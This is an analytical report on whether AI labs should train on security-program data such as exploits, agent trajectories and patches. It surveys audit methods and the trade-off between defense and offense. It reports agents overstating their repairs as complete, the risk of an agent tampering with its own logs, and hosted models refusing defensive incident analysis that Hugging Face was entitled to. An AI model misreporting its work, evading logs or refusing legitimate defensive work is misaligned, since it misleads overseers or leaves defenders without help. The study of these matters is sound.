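Separate storage keeps the tagged records where training systems have no permission to read them. This prevents a training team from including them in a broad collection of company data, and the history of permission changes is evidence of whether training systems had access. The protection ends with the first authorized export, such as when a reviewer pastes a report into a ticketing system.

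Access logs discourage misuse and help investigators find out who opened or copied a file, but they don't block anyone. They are useful only if the people they cover cannot edit them. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a log for AI agents that test systems by attacking them. Each entry includes a fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing or removing an entry breaks the chain at that point. Someone who controls the whole log can still rebuild the chain, and the design detects this only if the chain is also anchored, for example by giving another party a copy of the latest fingerprint. An agent might also tamper with its own log, so *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a design that keeps the log store and the signing key out of reach of the tools the agent can call.

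Anthropic offers eligible organizations logs showing who has accessed their conversation data. These logs give customers some evidence of their own, but they cover only access through the system that keeps them, and they don't show what people did with the data afterwards.

Deleting a record prevents any later use of that copy and leaves an entry in a log. It doesn't affect other copies or a model that has already trained on the record. It also makes audits harder, because nobody can compare a deleted record with a training set. The laboratory can keep the record's fingerprint, but that will match only an exact copy.

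A training gate is software that checks the tags on a proposed training set before the run begins. It rejects files whose tags forbid training and writes a report of what it rejected. A strict gate also rejects files with no tag, so the laboratory has to tag everything it trains on, including text collected from the web. A gate that relies on tags alone will let through any copy of a forbidden file whose tag has been replaced with a permissive one.

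The gate can therefore compare the text as well. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) selected texts that a model had not trained on by indexing the model's full training data and discarding any candidate if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared there. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.) A laboratory could search a training set for program records in the same way, which would catch lightly edited copies. A simpler method is to put one fixed, unusual string in every restricted record and search for it before each training run.

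After a training run, the developer can sign a list of the files it used. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version, in which the developer combines fingerprints of the data and the training steps into a single signed fingerprint. The developer can later reveal part of the material and show that it was included in that fingerprint. Signing prevents the developer from changing the list afterwards, but the developer could still have left a file off before signing.

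The list also has to identify the model that the training run started from. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, gives the example of a developer that trains first on its own privately collected data and then on the trust's data. A list of only the later data would not show the private data. The same problem arises if a developer trains one model on program data and then trains a successor on that model's outputs (distillation).

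### What gets past the controls

A summary of a restricted record should inherit the record's tag, and software can add the tag automatically when it writes the summary. A summary of several records should inherit the strictest of their rules. But an engineer who describes a flaw in a chat message creates new text with no tag, and a search for matching 13-token sequences probably won't find the message because the wording is different.

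Synthetic data is harder to trace. A laboratory could have a model study a thousand real flaws and write new practice code with the same kinds of mistakes. The new code might not share a line with the originals, yet it would keep much of their value for training. A ban on training on "records" could permit this code unless it also covered anything derived from the records. That broader ban is enforceable only if the laboratory logs which files the model could read while writing the code.

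Once maintainers publish a patch, the laboratory no longer controls it. The laboratory could keep its private report out of training and still train on the public patch, as everyone else can. To remove the patch from its own training data too, it would have to find every copy of the code, including those in other projects that use the library.

People can also carry lessons from the data into training, as in the dispute over bug bounty reports. An engineer who has read hundreds of trajectories could use that knowledge to design better training tasks. Access logs can show that the engineer opened the files, but no control can remove what the engineer learned. A laboratory could assign different people to handle program data and to design training, although this would be difficult for a company with few security experts. It would also need to decide whether tools built with program data can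 be used in training. If one team develops a scanner using restricted records and another uses it to generate training data, the records have influenced the model without entering the training set.

### Can a test on the finished model detect the data?

Outsiders who can't see the training data can try to test the model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to the tokens in text it was trained on than to those in similar text it wasn't trained on. In a membership inference test, the tester uses this difference to guess whether a particular text was in the training set.

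These tests are not very accurate. Shi and colleagues tried 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, so they could check every answer. They matched the texts inside and outside the training set for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. The two best tests tied with an average AUC of 0.68, which means that, given one text from the training set and one from outside it, they scored the training text higher 68% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One of these two, which was among the simplest tests, averaged only 0.59 on text from the first and largest stage of training. Curated math problems were the easiest to detect. The tests worked better on larger models up to 13 billion weights, but the improvement had leveled off at 32 billion. *CheckMIABench* (2026) also found limited success with a different family of models.

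Some earlier results looked better because researchers had compared older texts from the training set with newer texts from outside it. A test can then succeed by recognizing when a text was written instead of whether the model was trained on it. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC moved by as much as 0.42. Tests on vulnerability reports are especially prone to this problem because the reports are full of dates, version numbers and CVE numbers.

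Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To accuse a developer of training on a text, an auditor has to know how often the test would flag a model that wasn't trained on it. Measuring this would require retraining the model without the disputed text, which is far too expensive, and impossible for outsiders who don't know the rest of the data. Trying the test on other texts that were certainly not in the training data doesn't solve the problem, because the model may react unusually to the disputed text even if it wasn't trained on it.

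Publishing a flaw makes it even harder to tell whether a model was trained on the private report about it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could appear familiar with the Harry Potter books without having trained on them, because so many other pages discuss them. Similarly, a model that was never trained on Anthropic's private report on the wolfSSL flaw could describe the flaw after training on the CVE record, the patch and the news coverage.

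In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests for whether a text was used in training often give false positives on texts similar to the training data. They imagine an auditor presenting a positive result in court, where the accused company discredits it by showing how often the test is wrong on similar texts. Vulnerability reports closely resemble many others because they follow common templates and describe recurring kinds of mistakes.

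### Planting markers

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of evidence that a model trained on particular data. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a private document, it has almost certainly trained on some copy of that document. Another sound method is to plant random strings in the data before anyone can train on it, because the auditor can then calculate the rate of false accusations exactly.

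Suppose a security firm wants to know whether a laboratory trains on its reports. For each of 20 reports, the firm draws one string at random from 1,000 equally likely ones, puts it in the report and never uses the other 999. When a new model appears, an auditor measures the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 strings in that position. A report counts as a hit if its planted string has the highest probability.

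A model that never trained on the reports has no reason to favor the planted strings, so each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. The randomness comes from the firm's draw, which means that the calculation holds however oddly the model behaves. The chances for the 20 markers together are

P(no hits) = 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.9802

P(exactly one hit) = 20 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.0196

P(two or more hits) ≈ 1 − 0.9802 − 0.0196 ≈ 0.0002.

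One hit would therefore happen by luck about 2% of the time, which is too often to support a serious accusation. Two or more hits would happen by luck about once in 5,000 tests. The firm should have a third party record its choice of strings in advance, so that nobody can suspect it of picking them after seeing the results. If the firm later publishes a report, it should remove or replace the marker, because otherwise the model could have learned the marker from the public copy.

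Finding no hits is much weaker evidence. Training on a string once, among trillions of other tokens, may barely change the probability the model assigns to it. If training gave each planted string a 5% probability of coming first, 50 times the rate expected by chance, the auditor would still see no hits 36% of the time and fewer than two hits 74% of the time. The laboratory could also have trained on other reports that had no markers.

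The test detects copied text, so rewriting the report defeats it. A marker has no meaning, so a person or model that summarizes the report will leave it out, and a filter that removes random-looking text may remove it too. The new model can then learn everything useful in the report, including what would help an attacker, without ever seeing the marker. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes the same weakness in membership tests generally, since a paraphrase may keep the sensitive information but no longer match the original string.

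Some data already contains usable markers. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings that occur naturally in code and forum posts, such as file fingerprints and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate any number of fake strings in the same format and check whether the model treats the real ones differently. Individual strings were poor evidence, with an AUC of about 0.59 at best across the full data set used to train one of the models. With 100 strings at a time, the test correctly identified the training data in all 31 combinations of model and data set tried, and raised no false alarms in seven checks on data the models had not trained on.

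The method is more sensitive than counting hits because it uses the full ranking of each string, so it can pick up a small shift across many strings. It also works on data that nobody prepared in advance. Agent trajectories are likely to contain many suitable strings, including fingerprints of files that the agent created during a run and that appeared nowhere else. These strings are hard to filter out completely, and tens of thousands remained in Dolma, a heavily cleaned public data set. But the fake strings must match the real format exactly, since even a difference in capitalization caused false alarms. Rossi and colleagues also treat a negative result as inconclusive, so the test cannot prove that the data was left out.

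Because a model writes the trajectories, the laboratory could also watermark them. One method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and makes the model slightly favor words from one of them. A new model trained on enough of this text picks up a slight version of this preference. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected it when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. Program data would make up far less than 5% of a large model's initial training data, but it could exceed that share in a later training run focused on security. Having another model rewrite the text would largely remove the watermark.

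### Proving what went into a model

A developer could prove to outsiders what it trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer save a transcript of the training run, consisting of the data in order, the training code and regular snapshots of the weights. An outside verifier can repeat a few sections of the run and compare the results with the snapshots. Repeating the whole run would take too much computation, so the verifier checks the other sections by measuring memorization. A model's memorization of data is unusually strong just after training on it and then fades, so each snapshot should show a jump in memorization of the data listed just before it. The developer must also fix the random starting point and the order of the data in advance, which makes a convincing false transcript harder to construct.

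The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the cost of training. But Choi and colleagues say a verifier is nearly certain to miss a change that affects only a few data points, which is a serious weakness for program data. If each of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities came with a log of 100,000 tokens, the logs would make up less than 0.04% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. The checks would be more useful for a short, specialized run, where the same logs could be a large part of the data.

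In this method the verifier also sees the training data and the weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to avoid this. The developer loads the transcript onto a group of computers with no outside connection or permanent storage, which check whether the training run followed the rules without showing the verifier the data. The verifier would then have no records of unpatched flaws for attackers to steal.

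Cryptography offers stronger guarantees but costs much more. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that uses such proofs. The developer first commits to its training data and weights, so it can no longer swap them for others, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data and receive proven answers. For example, they could ask whether it includes a particular vulnerability report.

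Such proofs currently take too much computation for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a fairly small image-recognition network. Proofs may become practical sooner for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs of this kind, tied to the data's provenance and the rules on its use.

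Liang and colleagues prove a fact about the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well those weights predict them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens. An auditor could use this to run the marker test without seeing the weights. The 20,000 strings in the example above would take about 30 days at one proof per string, although packing several strings into each proof would shorten that. The auditor would also have to check that the committed model is the one the company really uses. The proof covers only the model's predictions, so it would miss rewritten data, as the ordinary marker test does.

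### What an outside audit would have to establish

A promise can be too vague to check even when the auditor has full access. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) requires a checkable claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The paper covers agents' actions, such as sending emails, but the same requirements suit training. For example, a laboratory could claim that no record tagged as Glasswing data entered any training run between January and June, under a named version of its policy.

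Under the rule Zhao and colleagues propose, one authenticated counterexample contradicts such a claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every training run, including small experiments, and that each run complied. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable. Signatures show that nobody has altered the entries, but not that every event has an entry, so the auditor needs an independent record to compare with the laboratory's list. For training, that could be a cloud provider's account of how much computing the laboratory used, which would reveal a large run missing from the list.

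In September, Anthropic promised never to train on enterprise data without permission and said it had always followed that rule. This may well be true, but Anthropic's statement cites no records that could confirm it. HackerOne offers outsiders somewhat more. It lists security certifications (ISO 27001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP) and invites researchers to attack its AI system through its bug bounty program. These checks can expose weak access controls or data leaks between customers, but HackerOne does not present them as audits of training data.

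It is unclear whether any leading laboratory submits its training data to an outside audit, because one could do so confidentially. An auditor bound to secrecy could carry out a modest audit without new cryptography by comparing the fingerprints of restricted records with the signed lists from security-related training runs, then searching the training text for near copies. This would catch carelessness and crude cheating, but not a laboratory that had rewritten the records or left a run off its lists.

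## Can the data be withheld from training without hurting defense?

A laboratory could probably keep exploits out of training without hurting defenders much. Withholding patches and reviewers' verdicts would hurt them more, because those records could help with repair, the slowest part of the work. Trajectories can mix offensive and defensive work, since one log can contain the search for a flaw, an attack on it and the repair. No published experiment has tested any of this on data from these programs, so these conclusions are inferred from related experiments and from what each kind of record contains.

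### What each kind of record would teach

| Record | Defensive task it could improve | Offensive skill it could feed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Showing which flaws are urgent; testing whether a protection stops a real attack | Turning a flaw into control of a system |
| Proofs of concept | Confirming a flaw; checking that a patch works | Triggering a flaw, the first step of many exploits |
| Trajectories | Searching one's own code; diagnosing and repairing flaws | Searching other people's software; recovering from failed attempts |
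| Triage verdicts | Discarding false alarms and duplicates | Choosing which suspected flaws to pursue |
| Severity ratings | Deciding what to fix first | Choosing the most damaging flaws |
| Patches and their tests | Writing repairs that maintainers accept | Working out from a new patch which flaw it fixes |

Every record helps both defenders and attackers to some extent, but not equally. Knowing that one report duplicates another saves a maintainer time but is almost useless to an attacker. A finished exploit helps an attacker directly, while a defender often needs to know only that someone built one.

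Proofs of concept are harder to classify. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle security requests, divides work on a flaw into analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit, each closer to a real attack than the one before. In one example, an old flaw in PHP, the proof of concept crashes PHP under a tool that detects memory errors, which demonstrates the flaw but gives an attacker little else. The public exploit opens a remote command line on the server. A laboratory could train on files like the first and withhold files like the second, but it would have to check what each file does, because public repositories use the terms "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently.

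Even a purely defensive training set usually needs triggers, the inputs that set off flaws. *CyberForge* (2026) describes making repair exercises by inserting flaws into working open-source software. The system accepts an exercise only if the original and altered versions both pass the software's ordinary tests and a trigger sets off the flaw in the altered version alone. Training on these exercises raised scores on a patch-writing test by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points across all six combinations of model and teacher tested. The best model's score rose from 58.0% to 72.7%. The developers needed triggers to confirm that the inserted flaws were real, and checking a patch also requires one.

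A laboratory can use a trigger in training without showing it to the model. The model proposes a patch, a separate program runs the trigger against the patched software, and the model receives only a pass or a fail. This prevents the model from copying the trigger, but the model can still learn to reproduce flaws itself. An agent repairing a flaw will often reproduce it first to see what goes wrong, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever steps lead to good patches.

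### Can a model learn to find flaws but not exploit them?

Anthropic has tried something close to selective withholding. According to ITPro, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, while training the model. For Opus 5, released in July, Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8.

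Opus 5 became good at finding flaws anyway. Quartz (2026) reported that it found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in a test based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But it produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. A defender would want roughly this combination of strong vulnerability finding and weaker exploit writing in a widely available model.

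The withheld training may explain the missing exploits, but so may other differences between the two models, such as their size. Weak programming doesn't explain them very well, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls the model the new state of the art on some coding tests. The withheld training is a less certain explanation because Anthropic has said it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, for cyber skills either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 attributes the model's cyber skills to general progress and does not compare versions trained with and without cyber tasks.

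*Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, which trained an open model on examples of exploit writing. The share of exploit-building capabilities the model demonstrated rose from 12.96% to 19.05%. Training aimed at ordinary coding had inconsistent effects on performance in hacking exercises, from a large decline to a clear improvement. Exploit examples seem to teach something that general programming does not reliably teach, although the gain was modest.

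OpenAegis is the best evidence against a clean separation between defensive and offensive training data. Yang and colleagues trained this model to detect flaws, write patches and answer security questions, and its score nearly doubled on CyberGym, where the task is to trigger a flaw. A training set built for defense can therefore substantially improve a skill that attackers also need. The training included running vulnerable programs, so the result doesn't show what effect training on patches alone would have had.

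### The case for teaching AI to attack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders should develop offensive AI. Its lead author, Terry Yue Zhuo, also led the CTF-Dojo experiment. The paper's argument has four steps, some stronger than others.

The paper's argument begins with the economics of crime. A sophisticated attack used to take so much skilled labor that criminals either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used crude tools on many. AI agents can tailor attacks to thousands of targets, and because each attempt costs little, the attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. This part of the argument has become more convincing since the paper appeared in February. The best CyberGym score it lists is 28.9%, and OpenAegis later scored about twice that. But the argument leaves out that failed attempts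 can also alert defenders.

Zhuo and colleagues also say that existing safeguards fail against people who run their own models. Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals, and no laboratory can update the safeguards on a copy it doesn't control. This is a good argument against relying on refusals but a weaker one against withholding data, because removing a model's refusals gives an attacker only the skills the model already has. Teaching it the missing ones would take data and computing. Zhuo and colleagues accept that safeguards may slow harmful uses temporarily, and a delay helps if people install patches in the meantime.

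Third, Zhuo and colleagues argue that controls on training data miss the main source of risk, which is the general ability to reason and write code. Many attacks depend on understanding how a system works, not on remembering an old exploit, so deleting exploits from the training data leaves that ability in place. An agent can also look up new information while it works. And a filter has to catch everything harmful, because an attacker needs to succeed only occasionally.

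Mythos Preview supports this step, since its skills appeared without any data from Glasswing. But if general reasoning accounts for most of a model's ability to attack, it presumably also accounts for most of its ability to find and repair flaws, so defenders lose little when a laboratory leaves program data out of training. Anyone who thinks withholding the data would seriously hurt defense has to believe that the data adds a lot, and data that adds a lot is worth guarding. If some records can be shown to help defense much more than offense, a laboratory can train on those and withhold the rest.

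Zhuo and colleagues note that data on complex real-world attacks is hard to obtain, and they recommend training offensive agents on trajectories collected from cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems. This is consistent with their doubts about filtering if adding rare, verified examples affects a model's abilities much more than removing common knowledge does. Program data consists largely of such examples, so their proposal gives a reason to control it.

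Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should build offensive agents, keep them inside audited ranges and release them in stages according to measured ability. The agents' logs would then help produce patches and tests, and train separate defensive agents that anyone could use. This would also control the data, because the attacks would stay in the range and only the patches, tests and defensive agents would leave it. It is unclear whether the released agents would be limited to defense. They are meant to analyze the root causes of flaws, which involves understanding how someone can trigger them, and Zhuo and colleagues report no experiment that measures how much attacking skill the agents would also learn.

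### What defenders gained from access alone

The best evidence on Glasswing's defensive benefits comes from the economist Thomas Mosk. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 firms that had access to Mythos Preview, the 12 launch partners and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from its models. The main comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026 and uses this equation:

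log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β(Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Nᵢₜ is the number of vulnerabilities in firm i's products that became public in month t. αᵢ accounts for each firm's usual level, δₜ accounts for changes that affected all firms in a given month, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. β is the additional change at the Glasswing firms after they got access. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 ≈ 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 more vulnerabilities per firm each month.

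The additional flaws included high-impact vulnerabilities, which rose about two and a half times. The firms' own teams were credited with about 4 vulnerabilities per firm each month before access and 32 after it, while reports from outsiders roughly tripled. A test using a pretend launch date one year earlier showed no effect, which makes it less likely that the firms were already pulling ahead before they had access.

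The size of the effect depends on which firms and months are compared. Chinese firms are generally smaller, follow different disclosure rules and use other AI tools. When Mosk instead compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms up to May 2026, the estimate was 0.339, an increase of about 40%. This comparison also leaves out the months with the largest rise, which came after the program expanded in June.

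The share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, about two thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4%. The number exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month, with no change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. A lower share does not necessarily mean fewer attacks, because the share halves if the total number of vulnerabilities doubles while the number exploited stays the same.

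Mosk calls the decline suggestive and notes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Before Glasswing began, attackers may already have developed many of the exploits they used in mid-2026, so any reduction might appear later. The study does show that the additional disclosures did not bring a matching rise in known attacks.

Mosk measured the effect of access to a model, not of training on the program's data. In the first two months, defenders benefited considerably from Mythos Preview, which had none of Glasswing's records in its weights because it predates them all. The later months are harder to interpret. The monthly estimates were mostly higher from June, when the partners got Mythos 5, but the study does not establish whether that came from the new model, the wider program or flaws found earlier. It also cannot show how much more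 defenders would gain from a model trained on program data.

### Repair is where data could help most

Mosk found that software companies fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them on, at least about as fast as before. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, but they cover only flaws that companies had fixed and published. The partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month, so many of the findings may still have been waiting for a fix. There is a clear backlog in open-source software, where maintainers had patched only about one in eight of Anthropic's reported findings by November.

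More exploits would do little to reduce that backlog. Better patches would help more if maintainers could trust them, but current models do not write them reliably. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in five software environments whose flaws had no public solution. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated, some still unpatched, and the fifth was a constructed variant of a protocol. Agents had to submit either an exploit or a repair, which fixed scoring programs rated from 0 to 1.

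| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Attack and repair are scored by different rules, so a gap between the columns doesn't measure how far ahead one side is. The two repair scores of zero are still informative on their own. The researchers chose the software because they knew it well, and five environments are too few to represent software in general.

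Many repairs that looked successful were incomplete. Heldt and colleagues found that, after a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, some of which involved unfinished work. In a separate experiment, an attacking agent could read the defender's patch before responding, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure overstates how often attackers got around a good patch, because the attacker also won if the repair broke the software, and many rounds continued the same session. Agents also overrated their work. In the nonpublic environments, they described 12 repairs with known scores as complete, but 9 of these earned less than full credit.

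These results suggest that maintainers' comments and rejected patches would help defenders most. They provide the examples that a model that writes patches needs, both of repairs that maintainers accepted and of repairs that looked right but failed, with the reasons. The final fix is normally public, but a program also has the patch it first suggested in its report, so it can pair the two.

*Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026) argues that AI learned offense first because a computer can easily check whether an exploit worked, whereas confirming that a defense holds takes much more knowledge of the system. Training on defense therefore needs many more human judgements than training on offense. If this is right, experts' verdicts are more useful to defenders than to attackers, who can often just try the attack. Defenders can test a patch by running the trigger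 and the software's ordinary tests, so Montenegro, an industry analyst, goes too far in saying that defense has no comparable test. However, the 92 intervals show how much that test can miss.

Exploits, like severity ratings, can help maintainers decide what to fix first. In *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, the newsletter writer fdaudens reports that ExploitGym's developers think generating exploits helps defenders judge which flaws are most dangerous. A model could learn much of this from a label recording whether anyone has exploited a flaw and under what conditions, without seeing the exploit code.

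A laboratory could therefore train on patches, tests, verdicts and ratings while leaving out exploits and the parts of trajectories that build them. The model would still learn some offensive skill, since a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. But a model can be good at repair without being the best at attack. Heldt and colleagues found that, on 209 publicly known flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs. A comparison of two models doesn't prove that selective training would work.

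Training on patches during an embargo would still call for the caution that Heldt and colleagues showed in protecting undisclosed flaws. They released anonymized scores and the scripts for analyzing them, but withheld the private source code, exploit instructions, raw trajectories and patches, and even the names of the nonpublic weakness types.

Heldt and colleagues also withheld the solutions because the tasks can't measure how a future model handles unfamiliar flaws if it has trained on the answers. Other researchers can ask them for controlled access to check the results. A laboratory that trains on all its program data would likewise lose some of its best test material, so it has a reason to set some of the data aside even if it sees no security risk.

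### Options between training and withholding

#### A specialist model for vetted users

A laboratory can train a separate model on exploits and restrict it to approved security teams, while training its general model only on patches and verdicts. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, though not necessarily on exploits.

This limits who can use the skill directly, but the laboratory has a more dangerous set of weights to protect from theft. It also has to avoid training the general model on the specialist's outputs, which would teach it the same skill. Defenders outside the approved group get less help, and a company under attack may not have time to apply. Such programs have to decide who qualifies and how quickly they can get access, as fdaudens points out.

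#### Past cases at run time

A laboratory can also keep control of the records by not training the model on them and instead giving it relevant ones while it works, as HackerOne does with bug reports. For a new flaw in a library that handles certificates, for example, the system might retrieve three earlier flaws of the same kind, with their patches and the maintainers' comments.

Heldt and colleagues tested a simpler kind of help, telling agents where in the code to look. Repair scores rose by 0.111 in two environments and 0.188 in a third, and did not change in the other two. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, the hints improved one of nine repairs and made no difference to the other eight. Information provided at run time can therefore help without training, but it doesn't give the model a skill it lacks. Retrieved cases might help more than location hints because they show how someone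 solved a similar problem.

The method works just as well for an attacker who obtains the records, as Zhuo and colleagues' argument about looking up information implies. It also uses extra computing, because the model has to reread the cases on every run.

#### Removable parts of a network

A third method trains the model on dangerous material but confines what the model learns from it to parts that the developer can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call this method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The research firm AE Studio developed it with Anthropic.

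A language model processes text through many layers, each of which contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds several small blocks, called modules, to each layer, with one module for each restricted subject. The output of the combined blocks is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

Here h_in is the input, E₁ is the general block, which is always on, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

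The training text needs subject labels. When the model trains on a batch of cybersecurity text, the general weights and the cybersecurity module both help predict it. Training always updates the module but updates the general weights on only some of these batches, so most of the specialized knowledge collects in the module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen during these batches, but in the main experiment they still learned from about half of them. On ordinary text, training always updates the general weights, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the model learns to work with or without one.

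After training, the developer can delete the cybersecurity module from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for vetted users. With four modules that can each be kept or deleted, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

Roland and colleagues measured how well each version predicted text on a subject and expressed the result as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the version did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. A good method keeps the ratio near 1 for permitted subjects and as low as possible for removed ones.

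The first test of GRAM used children's stories sorted by topic and a model with 26 million weights. The average ratio for topics that were kept was 0.95, against 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. The second test used a model with 800 million weights, trained on general text and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Removing a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed subject restored little more knowledge than it did in a filtered model, whereas the same fine-tuning mostly reversed an "unlearning" method applied after training. In a series of models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models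 grew.

Program data spreads into summaries and messages that carry no tag, so it matters how well each method handles unlabeled text. When only half of the training text had labels, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering (lower is better). Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module has specialized in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabeled text. Filtering can't catch that text, because it treats anything unlabeled as permitted.

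The experiments differ greatly from the problem a laboratory would face. The cybersecurity text was research papers, with no exploits or agent trajectories. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out attacks, and the largest model was far smaller than a leading one. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a restricted skill overlaps heavily with a permitted one, as attacking does with debugging. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

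Program data also arrives after a model's initial training, the stage GRAM is designed for. An adapter might suit this data better. It is a small set of additional weights that a developer trains on top of a finished model and can load or remove without changing the rest. Adapters did about as well as GRAM in most of these tests, but worse when labels were missing and when several adapters were active together. A laboratory could train one adapter on exploits, store it separately from the general model and load it only for vetted users. Whether an adapter can hold enough of the skill learned from exploits at the scale of a leading model is untested.

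### What restriction cost Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said the attack came from its own models, which it had been testing on hacking tasks with their refusals reduced. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its security team had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyze and first tried leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

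The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. With that model on its own computers, the team finished in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident, but wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

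The Hugging Face case shows that a restriction can leave defenders without help when they most need it, but it involved refusals, not withheld training data. The commercial models may well have had the necessary skill, and their providers could have fixed the problem by approving the team or improving the filter. If withholding data made models bad at reading attack logs, the problem would take longer to fix, because the laboratory would have to retrain the model, add an adapter or supply the missing material at run time.

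There is some reason to think that withholding the data wouldn't hurt defense. GLM-5.2 scores 21.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview, according to figures that Mosk cites from a US government evaluation. Yet GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct the attack, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. fdaudens, who worked at Hugging Face until 2025, concludes from the incident that attack and defense are a single capability. But for this task, at least, the defenders needed a model that could recognize an attack and would not refuse to analyze it, even if other models were better at carrying one out.

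## Could a competitor produce the same data?

Keeping program data out of training protects software only while attackers have no other way to get an equally skilled model. If a competitor trains one on its own data and lets anyone download it, attackers gain the skill anyway, and the laboratory that left its data out of training may have given defenders a weaker tool without making software safer. Guarding the records against theft also achieves little if a rival can make similar records, because that rival has little reason to steal them.

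A competitor doesn't need records of the same flaws, because a model can learn much the same thing from a mistake in wolfSSL as from a similar mistake in another library. The competitor could build its records from public flaws, generate them with its own model, or train on a stronger model's answers.

### Building from public flaws

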